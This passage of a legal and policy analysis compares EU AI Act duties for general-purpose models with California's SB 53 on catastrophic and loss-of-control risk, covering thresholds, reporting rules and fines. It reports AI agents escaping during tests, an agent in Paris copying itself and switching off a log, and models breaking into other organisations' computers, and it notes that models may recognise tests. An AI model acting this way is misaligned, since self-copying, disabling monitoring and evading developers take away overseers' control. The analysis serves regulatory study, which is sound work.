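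The main legal question is whether the Act applies. The agents escaped during tests, and some lawyers told journalists that the Act's exclusion for research and testing covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, which METR's template quotes, treat a model's life as beginning with its first large training run and count everything the provider later develops from that run as the same model. If a company tests a new version of a model that is already on sale, the model has been placed on the market and the exclusion should not apply. If the company tests a model from a new training run, it has not yet sold that model and has a much better argument for the exclusion. If that argument succeeded, the duty to assess risks from development would apply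 to the company only once it sold the model, and never if it kept the model for internal tests. The guidelines are not binding, however, and no court has ruled on the point.

### California's alternative

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law.

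SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

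| | EU: Article 55 and the Code | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for models | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations; the main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Minimum harm | No figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |
| Main duty | Assess and mitigate the risk; signatories proceed only if it is acceptable | Publish a framework for managing the risk and follow it |
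| Internal use before sale | Disputed | Expressly covered |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly sales, or €15 million if that is higher | $1 million per violation |

California's figures make it much clearer which disasters the law covers. But they set only a minimum, so 51 deaths and a billion deaths count as the same kind of risk, as they do on the EU grid. The law gives no figure for probability, and "material" leaves nearly as much room for judgement as "acceptable" does. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up. If 100 escaped agents each killed one person in unrelated accidents, none would reach the threshold. The gradual handover of decisions to AI would not reach it either.

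The agent in Paris probably did not cause a catastrophe under California's definition, since its copies had hurt nobody, but the company might still have to report it. SB 53 requires a report within 15 days if a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. It is unclear whether switching off a log counts as deception. The five-day rule in the EU's Code is clearer, because it depends only on whether the weights left secure storage.

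A company with €40 billion in yearly sales could be fined €1.2 billion in the EU, over a thousand times the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53. The California law relies more on publicity, on the theory that companies will find it hard to abandon public promises.

### Whether a law based on risk should regulate models

Martin Ebers, who criticised the Act's fixed categories, also objects to its rules for general-purpose models. He argues that regulating models contradicts a risk-based approach, because risk depends on how and where people use a technology. The same model can summarise novels or help run a power station. On this view, a computing threshold regulates the technology itself rather than its uses.

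The threshold is a rough measure. A company can train a small model on the output of a large one and gain much of the large model's ability with far less computing power. It can also make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or more computing time for each answer, without adding to the training total. Conversely, a badly trained model may exceed the threshold and be harmless.

The threshold can be defended as only a first filter, because the assessment that follows looks at what the model can do. Before training begins, a company can calculate how many operations it will take, and an authority can check the figure without agreeing with the company about anything else. The filter can err by subjecting a provider to an unnecessary assessment or by leaving a dangerous model without one.

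Capability is a better measure than computing power, and for loss of control it is probably the best available. To get the probability of active loss of control, an assessor multiplies the probabilities of its three conditions:

P(able) × P(tends to, if able) × P(has the opportunity, if both)

If tests show that a model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to copy itself to another computer, the chance that it escapes in this way is also at most 1 in 1,000, even if nobody knows its tendencies or future uses. Assessing the model's uses could not provide such a limit, because the provider of a general-purpose model cannot list them all.

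This works only while the model lacks the ability. Once it can copy itself, the first factor is 1 and no longer limits the risk. The risk then depends on the model's tendencies, which are hard to test if it recognises the test, and its opportunities, which depend on what access people give it. Ebers's objection is therefore stronger for the models of late 2026 than for those of 2024. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed that some models can already break into other organisations' computers, so a tier based on that ability can no longer rule out the danger. The Code lets companies include tendencies and risk estimates in their tiers but does not require it. For these models, a tier without them omits most of what determines the risk.
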